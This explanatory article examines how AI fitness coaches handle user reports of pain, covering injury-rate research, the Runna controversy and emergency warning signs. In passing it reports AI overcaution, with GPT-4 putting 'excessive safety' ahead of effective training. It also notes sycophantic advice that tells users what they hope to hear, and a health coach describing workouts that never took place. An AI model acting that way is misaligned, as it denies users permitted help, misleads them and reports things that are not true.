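# How AI health and fitness coaches should respond when users report pain or injury

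## AI coaches, pain and the two ways to get the answer wrong

An AI fitness coach is software that plans, adjusts or comments on a person's exercise. Some coaches use fixed algorithms, some use a language model (an AI system trained to produce text), and many now combine both. People use them to train for a first race, lift weights at home or start exercising again after years at a desk. Many users eventually tell the coach that something hurts, by typing, speaking, tapping a screen or giving a score out of ten. Each of these is a pain report, and the coach has to respond to it.

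Suppose a woman in the third week of a beginner's running plan types, "My shin hurts. Should I still do today's run?" She may have muscle soreness that will be gone in two days, or medial tibial stress syndrome, an irritation along the inner edge of the shinbone. Less probably, she has an early stress fracture. *A Prospective Study on Time to Recovery in 254 Injured Novice Runners* lists medial tibial stress syndrome among the most common diagnoses in recreational and elite runners, and cites earlier work in which novices most often injured the lower leg and knee. A physiotherapist would press along the bone, watch her hop and ask when the pain started, but the software has only her message and whatever data her phone and watch have collected.

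### What each kind of coach has to go on

Algorithmic training plans work from a questionnaire and a log of completed workouts. Runna does this for running and Fitbod for strength training. Peloton (2025), the exercise equipment company, gives a fairly full account of the inputs to its version, which is part of a set of features called Peloton IQ. The user picks one of four goals, her preferred types of workout, the number of days, the length of the sessions and her level of experience, and the software builds a week of training. The inputs don't include pain. Peloton does suggest its workout generator to anyone "too sore to squat today", because the generator lets people choose which muscles to train. But the user has to judge her soreness herself, and she tells the software only to leave out the legs, not why. Such apps are also becoming more conversational. Fitbod's founder, Allen Chen,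 told Coombes (2026), in *Resistance training was the core of health and fitness when we started*, that people now want to know why an app tells them to do something.

General chatbots start with the user's own words. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that they can get advice on workout routines, among other things. Users in the United States can also connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot then receives only the data that other apps share, which may not include some of their proprietary scores. The Star's *AI's role in fitness* (2026) describes a cyclist who linked his training records to Anthropic's Claude and learned from it that his heart rate had drifted in the last twenty minutes of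 a ride, a sign of fatigue. That information is useful to a cyclist, but it isn't enough to diagnose a sore knee.

Wearable assistants combine sensors and conversation in one product. Google released its Health Coach, which runs on Gemini models, worldwide in May 2026. In the opening conversation, users can mention injuries they are managing. The coach then draws on fitness, sleep, nutrition and menstrual-cycle data, local weather and, with the user's permission, medical records. The same month, Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) relayed a hands-on report of the coach describing workouts that had never taken place. Such an error is serious for a runner with a sore shin, because her recent running is the main thing the coach could check her complaint against.

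Sensors also do not measure pain, and improving them would not change that. The readiness score that Apple (2026) introduced for its newest watches runs from 0 to 10 and comes with one of four recommendations, from "Recover" to "Go For It". Apple lists recent activity, vital signs and sleep as the inputs. A runner who takes two days off because her shin hurts, and sleeps well, has probably improved all three. She could then get a recommendation to train hard even though her shin is no better.

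Camera-based form coaches can at least track how the user moves. On Peloton's newer machines, a camera counts repetitions during strength workouts and the software prompts corrections such as "keep your back straight". If the user beats her target with good form, the software suggests a heavier weight, and if her form is poor, it may suggest a lighter one. This rule is sensible for building strength, but the software would also suggest a heavier weight to a user who beats her target with good form despite a painful shoulder.

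There is some evidence that camera coaching works. *Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?* (Zucker, 2026) describes an experiment in which 216 people followed a 16-week resistance programme in an app built on MediaPipe Pose, a Google model that estimates body position from a smartphone camera. The software estimated movement with 97.2% accuracy, and participants did about as well as people do in programmes led by human trainers. But they were mostly young, healthy male students, and the researchers warned that the software could miss subtle compensations (the small changes people make to spare a sore part) and exercises unsuited to a particular condition, both of which matter when a user is in pain.

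So no coach measures pain, and the user's own account is the best evidence available. Language models have an advantage over questionnaires here. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) built a research chatbot on GPT-4 to see whether a model could draw out what sensors miss, such as a person's past experiences, circumstances and physical abilities. They tested it with 16 people, each with three months of their own wearable data. The participants felt comfortable telling it their concerns, and it gathered rich personal detail, but it used the sensor data less consistently. The test was small, with only one supervised session, and it was not about pain. The paper also notes that ordinary chatbots have been tuned to answer questions, which is a problem here because a coach should probably start by asking the user more about the sore shin.

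### Pain, damage and load

Pain does not measure damage, which makes reports of it much harder to respond to. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its standard definition of pain for the first time since 1979. The new text, as given in Physician's Weekly, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with "actual or potential tissue damage", or resembling an experience of that kind. The clause about resemblance covers pain where nobody can find any damage. The accompanying notes add that pain is always personal, that biological, psychological and social factors all influence it, and that it differs from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful or potentially harmful events.

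Pain and tissue damage do not always occur together. An ankle can go on hurting after the sprain has healed, and a bone can start to weaken under repeated impact before it hurts much. A pain score of 6 out of 10 therefore does not mean twice the damage of a 3, and a score of 1 does not rule damage out. Pain still provides some information about tissue, and the International Association for the Study of Pain links the two in its definition of pain, although it has never defined "tissue damage" itself. A coach should treat a pain report as evidence about the body, to be considered alongside other evidence, and as a real experience whatever the state of the tissue.

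The most useful of that other evidence is usually load, the amount and intensity of work placed on the body, including distance, speed, weight and repetitions. Load also distinguishes the two broad classes of injury. An acute injury happens at a specific moment, such as when someone turns an ankle or tears a muscle in a sprint, while an overuse injury builds up from repeated loading. According to *Factors Affecting Training and Physical Performance in Recreational Endurance Runners*, long runs raise the risk of overuse injury because they involve more impacts with the ground, while short, fast runs raise the peak forces and can cause a sudden overload. An exercise scientist's article republished by Stuff adds that sudden jumps in distance or lifting intensity can raise the risk of injury, and that AI-generated programmes may not take this into account.

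The distinction matters for the woman with the sore shin because she will not be able to identify a moment when she was injured. She ran three times a week, following her plan, and at some point her leg began to hurt. If this is an overuse injury, the plan may have caused it, and the plan is the one thing the coach controls.

### How often beginners get hurt

People who exercise get hurt often enough that an AI coach with many users should expect reports of pain or injury every day. The best pooled figures are for running. Videbæk, Bueno and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of Running-Related Injuries Per 1000 h of running*, found 17.8 injuries per 1,000 hours among novices and 7.7 among recreational runners. Three half-hour runs a week for twelve weeks come to 18 hours. At those rates, that is about one injury for every three novices who complete the plan and one for every seven recreational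 runners.

These numbers are uncertain. Estimates in the individual studies ranged from 2.5 to 33.0 per 1,000 hours, partly because researchers define injury differently. Some studies counted any pain that restricted running for a day, others only pain that restricted it for a week, and one included pain or stiffness that lasted through ten days of running. *Association of Shoe Cushioning Perception and Comfort With Injury Risk*, a more recent trial of leisure-time runners, reported only 3.4 per 1,000 hours. But all 60 of its running injuries were in the categories for 8 days or more, so it seems not to have counted shorter interruptions.

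If an injury is defined as pain that makes someone miss a day of running, an AI coach that tells every sore runner to take the day off will increase the number of recorded injuries. Injury counts from apps that give different advice are therefore comparable only if the definition excludes precautionary rest days.

Of the 119 participants in the same trial who reported an injury, 59 first reported one that did not come from running, such as an ankle sprained at soccer or an injury from a bicycle accident. A running app that relied only on its own log would miss the cause for about half of these people, so it would have to ask them how they were hurt.

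Most of these studies leave out pain that never interrupts training, such as ordinary soreness after unfamiliar exercise. Pain reports must therefore be more common than injuries, but the injury figures cannot show how much more common. The rates also don't apply to cycling, swimming or weight training, which load the body differently.

### Two ways to be wrong

Telling the woman to go for her run does no harm if her muscles are merely sore, but if the bone is already failing, each run adds to the damage. A problem that a few easy weeks might have settled can then become a fracture that takes months to heal. In rarer cases the harm comes from delay. Someone who reports chest pressure on a hill may need urgent care, and advice about pacing delays it. Katy Vieira, a physical therapist whom Zucker interviewed, warns that doing too much too soon can be dangerous and undermine a patient's confidence.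 She mentions programmes that send people back to runs of three or four miles after an injury, where her clinic would alternate walking and running. Language models are particularly prone to giving overly permissive advice because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they hope to hear.

Now suppose the coach tells her to stop running until the pain has gone and to see a doctor. That may well be the safe answer for the company, but the user loses fitness, learns to treat ordinary soreness as a threat, and may not resume a habit that is only three weeks old. Physical inactivity is one of the leading risk factors for death, so if the advice makes her give up exercise, it has harmed her, even though no one will report it as an incident.

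Software does make this mistake. A 2023 study that Zucker cites found that GPT-4 often put "excessive safety" ahead of effective training. Keith Diaz, an exercise physiologist at Columbia University, says in the American Heart Association's *What's the best way to use AI in your workout?* that AI can be too cautious. The first finding concerns a model several generations old, and the second is one expert's impression. The most useful figure would be how many people gave up exercise after needless advice to rest, and neither source provides it.

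A rough calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the chance that today's run turns the complaint into an injury, *L* the days of training lost to that injury, and *r* the days lost by resting. If rest would prevent the injury, resting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *r*. For a 28-day injury and a two-day rest, the break-even point is a chance of about 7%, so a short rest is worth taking even when injury is fairly unlikely. For a two-week rest, the break-even point rises to 50%, and that much rest is surely too long for most sore shins. The calculation doesn't work for a possible heart attack, because the harm can't be measured in training days, and almost any real suspicion of one justifies sending the person to emergency care.

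The sum also leaves out changing the session, which is often the best option. The woman could walk today, cycle, or run half the distance on flat ground. If that spares the shin and keeps her in the habit, *r* falls close to zero and much of the dilemma goes away. A coach that can only say "go" or "rest" will make more of both errors than one that can also adjust the workout.

### Guiding exercise without diagnosing

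The companies say their products do not diagnose. OpenAI says its health feature supports medical care, and it directs people with urgent symptoms to professionals. Google says on a help page that its coach cannot evaluate photos of physical symptoms, and it tells users in pain not to rely on the coach to judge whether an exercise is safe. But on the same page, Google gives "I've injured my foot" as an example of what users can tell the coach so that it will adjust their plan.

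It is hard to see how a coach could follow both instructions. Any plan it writes for someone with an injured foot involves a judgement about what that foot can handle. The coach makes that judgement whether it replaces a run with an upper-body session or leaves the run in. A disclaimer may settle who is responsible, but the coach has still given the user a workout based on that judgement.

A more workable rule would let the coach make decisions about exercise but not diagnose conditions. The coach should not tell the woman whether she has a stress fracture, because that takes an examination and perhaps a scan. It can still ask where the pain is, when it began and whether it gets worse as she runs, and check how quickly she has increased her distance. It can then keep the session, change it, cancel it or direct her to someone who can examine the leg. Personal trainers work under roughly the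 same limit, though they can also see whether she is limping.

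## Injuries attributed to app-based coaching

An app that writes a user's training plan may have helped cause the pain the user reports. In early 2026, runners on TikTok, Reddit and Threads said this had happened to them. Their complaints centred on Runna, an app with about 2 million monthly users that belongs to Strava, the network on which people log and share their exercise. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that physical therapists were seeing several Runna-related injuries a week. The5krunner's *Runna*, a commentary by a coach who blogs about endurance technology, lists the injuries as stress fractures, shin splints (medial tibial stress syndrome) and Achilles tendinopathy, a painful condition of the tendon above the heel. All are typical of people who increase their training faster than their bodies can adapt. Runna responded by adding features that let users lower the intensity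 of their plans.

The company also told TechRadar that "Runna plans are not created by AI" (*Are AI training apps like Runna putting you at risk of injury?*). It said experienced coaches design the plans and an algorithm then adapts them to each runner's progress, feedback and performance. Users can change the volume and difficulty whenever they like, and a "Not Feeling 100%" feature lets them adjust their training when they have an ache. *Is Runna AI?* (the5krunner, 2026) notes that earlier reporting described a mixture of human coaching, machine learning and generative AI. Runna has not published how its algorithm works, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions follow fixed rules and which the software has learned from runners' data.

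Anyone trying to fix the problem would need to know whether a coach or an algorithm chose the distance and pace, though the effect on the runner's shin is the same either way. A coach's template that is too hard for beginners needs a different fix from an algorithm that increases the pace too readily.

In the summer of 2026 Loughborough University announced a review of Runna's training logic, commissioned by Runna and led by the exercise physiologist Richard Blagrove. It covers how the plans progress pace and distance, distribute intensity and build in recovery. The Wall Street Journal had pointed to the same areas in February, according to the5krunner's *Runna's Loughborough review targets its injury-prone areas* (2026). By 12 November Runna had released the first changes, which lengthened the return to training after its Holiday Mode and capped one session a week in seven-day plans. The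 review's stated task is to compare the plans with published research, and the announcement doesn't mention counting how many users get hurt.

### How an adaptive plan could injure someone

The suspected mechanism starts with how such a plan measures success. Runna bases its plan on an estimated race time and applies that level of fitness to every distance. According to TechRadar, if a runner seems likely to beat her goal, apps of this kind change the plan to aim for a faster finish. In Tom's Guide's *Runna just announced a new partnership*, Steph Kessell, Runna's head coach and an Olympic marathon runner, said the app advises people who miss their pace targets to slow down and might tell those who run more than they committed to that they could increase their training.

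Pace is a reasonable guide to someone's fitness, but a poor guide to how much load their bones and tendons can take. Fitness can improve within weeks. *Risk factors for overuse injuries in short- and long-distance running* (van Poppel, 2021) notes that ligaments adapt to training load relatively slowly. Running also causes microscopic damage, which the body repairs between sessions. When tissue has too little time to remodel, the damage accumulates and the risk of an overuse injury rises, according to *Effects of running distance on per-step and cumulative lower-extremity loading*.

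Suppose the woman with the sore shin had cycled for years before she took up running. Her heart and lungs are fit, so she easily beats her first targets, then meets the harder ones the software sets. But her shinbone has had only three weeks of running. Her pace would probably not reveal any trouble until her leg hurt enough to slow her down, and by then the plan would have raised the load several times.

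This is plausible, and Kessell herself warns that coaches often get carried away and increase volume and intensity at the same time. She says Runna plans that balance carefully. Public evidence about the app doesn't show whether its algorithm pushes fit beginners too fast, but research on running in general can show which kinds of increase are associated with injury.

### Single runs and the 10 percent rule

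Many runners follow a rule of thumb that distance should grow by no more than 10% at a time, which they usually apply to the weekly total. Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025), in *How much running is too much?*, tested that idea on 5,205 adults who recorded their runs with Garmin devices over 18 months. They compared three measures of a sudden increase:

- the distance of a single run against the longest run of the previous 30 days
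- the week's distance against the preceding three weeks, known as the acute:chronic workload ratio
- the week's distance against the week before

During the study, 1,820 of the runners (35%) got injured. Only the first measure was related to injury in the way the rule implies. Compared with runs that were shorter than the longest recent run or exceeded it by up to 10%, runs that were 10% to 30% longer went with a 64% higher injury rate, and runs 30% to 100% longer with a 52% higher rate. When people more than doubled their longest recent run, the rate was 2.28 times as high. Week-to-week change showed no relationship with injury, and bigger jumps in the workload ratio went with fewer injuries.

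Two hypothetical runners show why the choice of measure matters. Both have been running 5 km three times a week. The first adds a fourth 5 km run, which raises her weekly total by a third, far more than the 10 percent rule allows, but none of her runs is longer than before. The second follows the rule by keeping her total at 15 km, but she splits it into runs of 4, 4 and 7 km, so her longest run is 40 percent longer than any she did in the past month. This cohort's data suggest that the second runner has the higher risk of injury.

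The study also does not show that 10% is a safe limit. *How much running is too much?*, which two of the study's researchers wrote for BMJ, says that increases of 1% to 10% also carry some risk and that the results still need confirmation. Injury rates did not rise steadily with the size of the increase. Participants also chose their own runs, so something else about the days when people run unusually far may account for part of the effect. Their average age was 46 and only 22% were women, so they are a poor match for a young woman in her third week of running.

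Other research has had mixed results. In a small group of competitive runners, Dijkhuis (2020) found that injuries tended to follow a rise in the workload ratio. A trial protocol, *Enhanced injury prevention programme for recreational runners (the SPRINT study)*, cites earlier work in which weekly increases of more than 30% were associated with more injuries. By contrast, *Assessing the relationship between training load and injury in ultramarathon runners* found that sudden changes in the ratio had little effect and that the runners who trained least had the higher risk. I would therefore put moderate weight on the single-run finding and very little on any exact percentage.

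The absolute risk is also small. In the cohort, about one runner was injured for every 320 sessions, and a 64% increase would bring that to about one in 200. That is far too low to justify cancelling a healthy runner's session, but she loses almost nothing by shortening it from 7 km to 5.5 km. An app that holds her log can make this check before every session.

The study measured distance but not pace, and part of the complaint about Runna is that it makes people run too fast. One reader commenting on the5krunner's article found the training paces "always borderline too fast" and even the easy days a grind. The best evidence on load therefore supports caution about long runs, but the suspected mechanism, in which good performances lead to harder targets, remains largely untested.

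Some of the pressure to increase distance quickly comes from the runner's goal rather than the app. To go from a longest run of 10 km to the 32 km common in marathon training, a runner needs thirteen weekly increases of 10%. A 16-week plan with three lighter weeks before the race has room for only thirteen. If she misses one long run through illness, any plan that still gets her to 32 km on schedule must include an increase of more than 10%, whether an app or a human coach wrote it.

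### Why the reports cannot show a higher injury rate

Runna has so many users that several injuries a week would be expected even if the app did no harm. Suppose each of its 2 million monthly users ran for just one hour a week. At the rate of 7.7 injuries per 1,000 hours that Videbæk and colleagues calculated for recreational runners, they would suffer about 15,000 injuries a week. At the much lower rate in *Association of Shoe Cushioning Perception and Comfort With Injury Risk*, they would still suffer nearly 7,000. Therapists would see plenty of injured Runna users at either rate, and also if the app had raised the rate by half, so their reports can't show whether the app causes injuries.

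A therapist's caseload also reflects which training plans are popular. If a third of the runners in a town switch from magazine plans to Runna, about a third of the injured runners the therapist sees will soon be Runna users, even if injuries are no more common with the app.

Chinmay Gupte, an orthopaedic surgeon, says someone would have to compare app users with similar runners who follow a magazine plan, a club schedule or a human coach over the same period. Nobody has published such a comparison. He adds that almost all the critics in the coverage are running coaches, who compete with the app, but grants that coaches are well placed to notice a pattern first. The well-known runner whose stress fracture set off the debate blames her own intensive training, not Runna.

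Other anecdotes favor the apps. In *why i use runna app for marathon* (2026), the Running Unfiltered blogger says she injured herself while training for her first marathon without an app, because she added distance too fast and ran nearly everything hard. She reports no injuries in a year with Runna. But she also says that she is not a beginner and knows when to back off, which is the skill critics think new users lack.

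Even a proper count of injuries would be misleading if it ignored who chooses the app. An app that attracts novices will have many injuries however good its plans are. Previous injuries and body weight also matter. *Runners with a high body mass index and previous running‐related problems* identifies people with both as the group at highest risk.

Selection can also distort results in favour of training apps. In *Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics*, a study of 7,391 Garmin users, people who followed a structured programme had slightly fewer injuries, a difference of 4.4 percentage points after 1,000 km. People who ran seven times a week also had far fewer injuries than others, but daily running is unlikely to have protected them. More likely, people who get hurt easily don't keep running every day. Similarly, people who manage to follow a programme may be sturdier to begin with.

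Runners blamed plans that were too hard, rather than bad advice about pain. Neither the5krunner nor TechRadar describes anyone who reported an injury to an app and was told to train through it. But an app can have much the same effect without giving that advice. If a runner's shin hurts and she doesn't tell the app, the next day's intervals stay on the calendar, and a beginner may well take that as an instruction.

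### The claim of a 43% lower injury rate

According to Endurance.biz, Runna has said in its defence that it "estimates a 43% lower self-reported rate of injury per 1000 hours of training" than the benchmark in a 2015 *Sports Medicine* meta-analysis by Videbæk and colleagues. Loughborough's announcement of its partnership with Runna does not include the claim.

The meta-analysis contains two benchmarks, 17.8 for novices and 7.7 for recreational runners, and Runna has not said which it used. The5krunner calculates that a 43% reduction would give an injury rate of about 10.1 from the novice benchmark or 4.4 from the recreational one. A rate of 10.1 would be 43% below the relevant benchmark if most of Runna's users are novices, but nearly a third above it if most are recreational runners.

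The two figures may also count different hours. Videbæk and colleagues counted injuries per 1,000 hours of running, while Runna's claim refers to hours of training, and its plans include strength work. Someone who runs for three hours a week and lifts weights for one has four hours of training. If Runna counts all four, her injury rate is a quarter lower than if it counted only running, for the same number of injuries.

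The comparison also depends on who gets counted. Most of the studies behind the benchmark enrolled uninjured people and followed them for a fixed period, whereas an app's users can leave at any time. A runner with a stress fracture has little reason to keep opening a running app, let alone fill in its survey, so an app that relies on voluntary reports will tend to miss its worst cases. The definition of injury matters just as much. Even the more favourable reading of Runna's claim, 4.4, would be about 30% higher than the 3.4 in the recent shoe trial.

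The claim may still be true. Runna could make it informative by publishing the number of injuries, the hours, the definition of injury, the share of beginners, and how many people it asked and how many answered.

### Adverse events in trials of digital exercise

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem because participants are assigned to the digital programme at random. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Digital outdoor exercise program for obese patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, assigned 240 adults in Shanghai either to a smartphone programme of outdoor aerobic exercise and strength training or to supervised sessions in a clinic. Peixoto, Matioli and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility, safety, and adherence of a remote physical and cognitive exercise protocol*, gave women aged 60 and over either a combination of physical and mental exercises or gentle stretching. Both groups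 took part remotely, half the time in live video classes and half with recorded ones.

| Trial and group | People | Adverse events | Serious or severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: smartphone programme | 120 | 10 people (8.3%) | 3 people |
| Cui and colleagues: clinic sessions | 120 | 12 people (10.0%) | 3 people |
| Peixoto and colleagues: combined exercises | 15 | 5 mild (33.3%), 1 moderate | 0 |
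| Peixoto and colleagues: stretching | 14 | 3 mild (21.4%) | 0 |

In the Shanghai trial, the most common exercise-related complaint was knee pain, with five cases in the smartphone group and four in the clinic group. The exercise caused one serious event, a severe muscle sprain in the smartphone group. These numbers are reassuring but too small to prove that the two approaches are equally safe. By a standard calculation, they are compatible with anything from well under half as many adverse events in the smartphone group as in the clinic group to nearly twice as many. The paper's reporting is also careless in places, with tables that give results in weeks "after the surgery" although the trial involved no surgery.

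The Brazilian trial is weaker evidence. It compared two kinds of remote exercise, so it can't show whether remote coaching is riskier than coaching in person. Of the 50 women, 21 dropped out in the first month, and the adverse event data cover only those who stayed. Nearly all the events were mild muscle pain or tiredness, which is about what one would expect from people starting to exercise.

More importantly, the participants had protections that ordinary app users lack. In Shanghai, a physician screened everyone first, and the trial excluded people with significant joint or muscle disorders. Coaches called every week and adjusted the exercises, and staff eased the programme for anyone who showed discomfort. The exercise was of moderate intensity, and participants were not training for a race. A Runna user may already have a sore knee, a marathon in four months and no coach who calls to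 check on them. The Shanghai trial supports using an app with a human coach, but neither trial tested software that decides by itself how to respond to pain.

### The data companies already hold

The companies already record most of the data needed for a better answer. Runna has records of what each plan prescribed and when the algorithm changed it. Its users' logs show what they ran, and sudden gaps could indicate unreported injuries. Strava, Runna's parent company, also has logs from runners who don't use Runna, who could serve as a comparison group.

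The main gap is the lack of regular injury surveys of all users, not just those who complain. Fontana, Egbert and Toresdahl (2026) showed that this method works in *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners*. They sent weekly surveys to people training for the 2022 New York City Marathon and, with the runners' consent, obtained their training logs from Strava. Of the 894 people who enrolled, 643 had usable logs, and 48% of those had at least one injury that made them change their training.

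With the same data, Runna could compare its users with other runners of similar age, experience, recent distance and injury history. An experiment would be even more convincing. The company could randomly give new users one of two default rates of progression, both within the range it already offers, and count the injuries. If 30% of beginners normally get hurt during a plan and a gentler default would reduce that to 27%, a trial with about 3,600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would include well under 1% of Runna's monthly users.

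Data of this kind are much less useful for predicting which healthy runners will get hurt next week. Fontana and colleagues trained a model on surveys and running logs. It performed poorly among people who were not already modifying their training, scoring 67% at ranking runners by injury risk, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

The runners' own reports were more informative. About 4% of runners who reported no injury in a given week had to change or stop their training because of injury the next week, compared with 16% of those who reported an injury but were still training as normal. Another 29% of the injured runners who were still training as normal reported no injury a week later. A pain report from a runner who is still following the plan is therefore a warning, but the coach needs to find out more before it can tell whether the injury is likely to get worse or clear up.

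## Telling ordinary discomfort from injury and emergency

People describe very different problems in the same words, so a coach needs to find out more. "My legs are killing me" could come from someone who did her first squats two days ago, from a runner with a crack in her shinbone or, very rarely, from someone whose muscles are breaking down fast enough to harm her kidneys. A coach can largely tell these cases apart by asking a few questions.

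### What exercise normally feels like

Effort and burning occur during the session. Effort is the hard breathing, pounding heart and heavy limbs that come on as the work gets harder and settle within minutes of easing off. Burning builds up in the working muscle during a long set or a sprint and fades soon after the person stops. Neither should feel sharp or last until the next morning.

People can mistake delayed soreness for an injury because it starts after the workout. *Rethinking neurophysiology of delayed onset muscle soreness* (Jemni, Quodling and colleagues, 2026) reports that it develops within several hours of exercise, peaks between 24 and 72 hours and generally clears up in five to seven days. It is worst after unfamiliar exercise, especially when a muscle lengthens under load, as the thigh muscles do when someone lowers into a squat or runs downhill. *Eccentric Muscle Contractions*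 describes a dull ache that people usually feel when they press, tense or stretch the muscle.

Ordinary muscle soreness after exercise can be strong. In *MRI T2 mapping and shear wave elastography for identifying main pain generator*, researchers used exercise to make people's calves sore and had them rate the pain from 0 to 100. When they walked downstairs, their pain averaged 22 after one day, 58 after two and 11 after three. At rest the average never rose above 6, and everyone's pain was gone within a week. A user could therefore report bad pain on the stairs and almost none in a chair, and have only ordinary soreness.

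*Eccentric Muscle Contractions* notes that the intensity of soreness correlates poorly with other signs of muscle damage, and Jemni and colleagues cite high-resolution scans of sore calves that showed no injury. Timing and location are more useful than a pain score for telling soreness from injury.

### Signs of injury

Someone who tears a muscle or ligament can usually identify the moment it happened, and may have felt or heard a pop. The pain is usually in one place, often at a joint or over a bone, and on one side of the body. Swelling or bruising may follow, and the person may limp or be unable to put weight on the leg. Ordinary discomfort, such as tired thighs after squats, rarely has any of these features.

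*Sprains and strains*, a public guide from Britain's National Health Service, sorts symptoms by urgency. It advises emergency care if the person heard a crack when the injury happened, the limb has changed shape, there is numbness or tingling, or the skin has turned blue, grey or cold, because the person may have broken a bone. It advises contacting the non-emergency helpline for severe or worsening pain, heavy swelling, marked stiffness, pain when putting weight on the injury, an injury that hasn't improved with home treatment, or fever or shivering, which could mean an infection.

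The same page lists being unable to bear weight among the ordinary symptoms of a sprain. Both statements are right. Most people who can't stand on a twisted ankle have only sprained it, but a few have a fracture, so the symptom alone isn't enough to tell a sprain from a fracture.

The coach can look for signs of an overuse injury by comparing pain across sessions. Muscles adapt to repeated exercise, and Jemni and colleagues report that soreness diminishes as training continues, so a third identical leg workout should hurt less than the first. Pain that starts earlier or grows stronger with each session suggests an overuse injury, and if it is over a bone, it may indicate a bone stress injury. Pain at night is also less typical of ordinary soreness, which nearly vanishes at rest, although a sore muscle can hurt when someone rolls onto it.

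In the first two or three days, a mild muscle strain and delayed soreness can feel much the same. A coach can ask about the pain again the next day more easily than a clinic can. Soreness should be fading by the fourth day.

### Seven emergencies

A few conditions are too dangerous for the coach to wait and ask again. In the table, the signs of a heart problem come from the NHS's *Chest pain* and from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. The signs of muscle breakdown come from a US military guideline, WHEC's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Management of Exertional Rhabdomyolysis in Warfighters* (2025). The signs of nerve compression come from *Let's Be Honest*, an article about malpractice cases. The other entries are standard teaching in emergency medicine.

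| Emergency | What the user may report | Why it is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Heart problem | Pressure, squeezing or burning in the chest, perhaps spreading to an arm, the neck, jaw or back; sweating, nausea or breathlessness with it; fainting during exercise | A blocked artery kills heart muscle, and an abnormal rhythm can stop the heart |
| Exertional heat stroke | Confusion, strange behaviour, staggering or collapse during hard exercise, with or without sweating | Body temperature above about 40 °C damages the brain and other organs until someone cools the person |
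| Severe muscle breakdown (rhabdomyolysis) | Muscle pain out of proportion to the workout, swelling, weakness, cola-coloured urine | Muscle contents leak into the blood, where they can damage the kidneys and upset the heart's rhythm |
| Acute compartment syndrome | Tight, rapidly worsening pain in a limb, usually after a fracture or heavy blow; worse on stretching the muscle; tingling or numbness | Pressure inside the muscle's sheath cuts off its blood supply, and tissue can die within hours |
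| Pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine (cauda equina syndrome) | Back pain with numbness between the legs, trouble passing or holding urine or stool, new sexual problems, or weakness in the legs | The loss of bladder, bowel and sexual function can become permanent |
| Concussion | Headache, dizziness, confusion or memory gaps after a blow to the head or body; repeated vomiting, growing drowsiness or a seizure are worse signs | Bleeding inside the skull can look the same at first, and a second blow before recovery can do far more harm |
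| Blood clot | One calf or thigh swollen, warm and painful without an injury; sudden breathlessness, chest pain on breathing in, or coughing up blood | Part of the clot can travel to the lungs and block the blood flow |

Heat stroke is especially hard to detect for a coach that relies on typed messages, because a confused runner is unlikely to send one, or to send a coherent one. The Faculty of Pre-Hospital Care's *consensus statement on the prehospital management of exertional heat illness* (2025) stresses that early recognition and treatment can significantly change the outcome. So the coach should probably teach users the signs before a hot session and tell them to train with someone. Developers using the American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) heat statement should also read its corrigendum, which the journal published after readers raised concerns.

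Heat illness and exertional muscle breakdown can occur together. WHEC cites a study of US service members hospitalized with exertional muscle breakdown, in which 60% of cases also involved heat illness. A user who reports dark urine after a hot run may need treatment for both.

### Heart symptoms that people explain away

The NHS's *Chest pain* tells people to call an ambulance for sudden chest pain that doesn't go away, but to see a GP about pain that comes and goes or passes quickly. Chest pressure that appears whenever a runner climbs a hill and stops when she rests would fall into the second group. The coach should still cancel her training, because this pattern is typical of a narrowed heart artery and the NHS distinction affects only how quickly she needs help. For children and adolescents, *Chest Pain in Children and Adolescents in the Emergency Department* ranks chest pain during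 exertion as the most worrying kind.

Fainting during exercise needs the same caution even if the person feels fine afterwards. NICE tells clinicians to refer anyone who blacks out during exertion for an urgent heart assessment, and a specialist should review the referral within 24 hours.

Many people show none of these signs before a cardiac emergency. In the Danish study *Sudden cardiac death caused by myocarditis in persons aged 1–49 years*, 711 people died suddenly from heart conditions other than inflammation of the heart muscle. Records from their last year showed symptoms in 42% of them, with chest pain in 18% and fainting in 8%. *Relevance of the Get Active Questionnaire for Pre-Participation Exercise Screening* cites a lower figure for exercise-related cardiac arrest in adults, with warning symptoms in 21.4% of cases. Even a coach that handled every report of chest pain perfectly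 would therefore have had no warning of most of these events.

How the coach words the question also matters. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in Norwegians aged 12–49 years* found that a substantial proportion of patients had had symptoms only at rest or in everyday life, so "Do you get chest pain when you exercise?" would have missed them. In *Experiences of cardiac arrest survivors among young exercisers in Norway*, ten participants recalled symptoms such as dizziness, fainting and chest pain. Most had not sought care because they blamed stress, tense muscles, lack of sleep or caring for small children. One had fainted and seen an ambulance crew, who did not record an ECG because they thought the problem was a bruised head. An AI coach with data showing a week of poor sleep could easily blame such symptoms on lack of sleep too.

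None of these studies shows how often chest pain is a false alarm, because they included only people who had a cardiac arrest or died. The NHS says most chest pain isn't serious. The argument for stopping exercise anyway is that continuing could be fatal when the pain is serious.

### Sore muscles or muscle breakdown

Rhabdomyolysis is the emergency that looks most like delayed soreness. Both follow hard, unfamiliar exercise and can hurt badly on the second and third days. According to WHEC, soreness that has not improved after five to seven days suggests muscle breakdown, but by then the kidneys may already be damaged. The coach therefore has to ask about other signs that distinguish the two, such as swelling, weakness (especially around the hips and shoulders), a joint that no longer bends or straightens properly, and urine colour. *From Routine Blood Tests to Metabolomics* adds passing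 less urine than usual.

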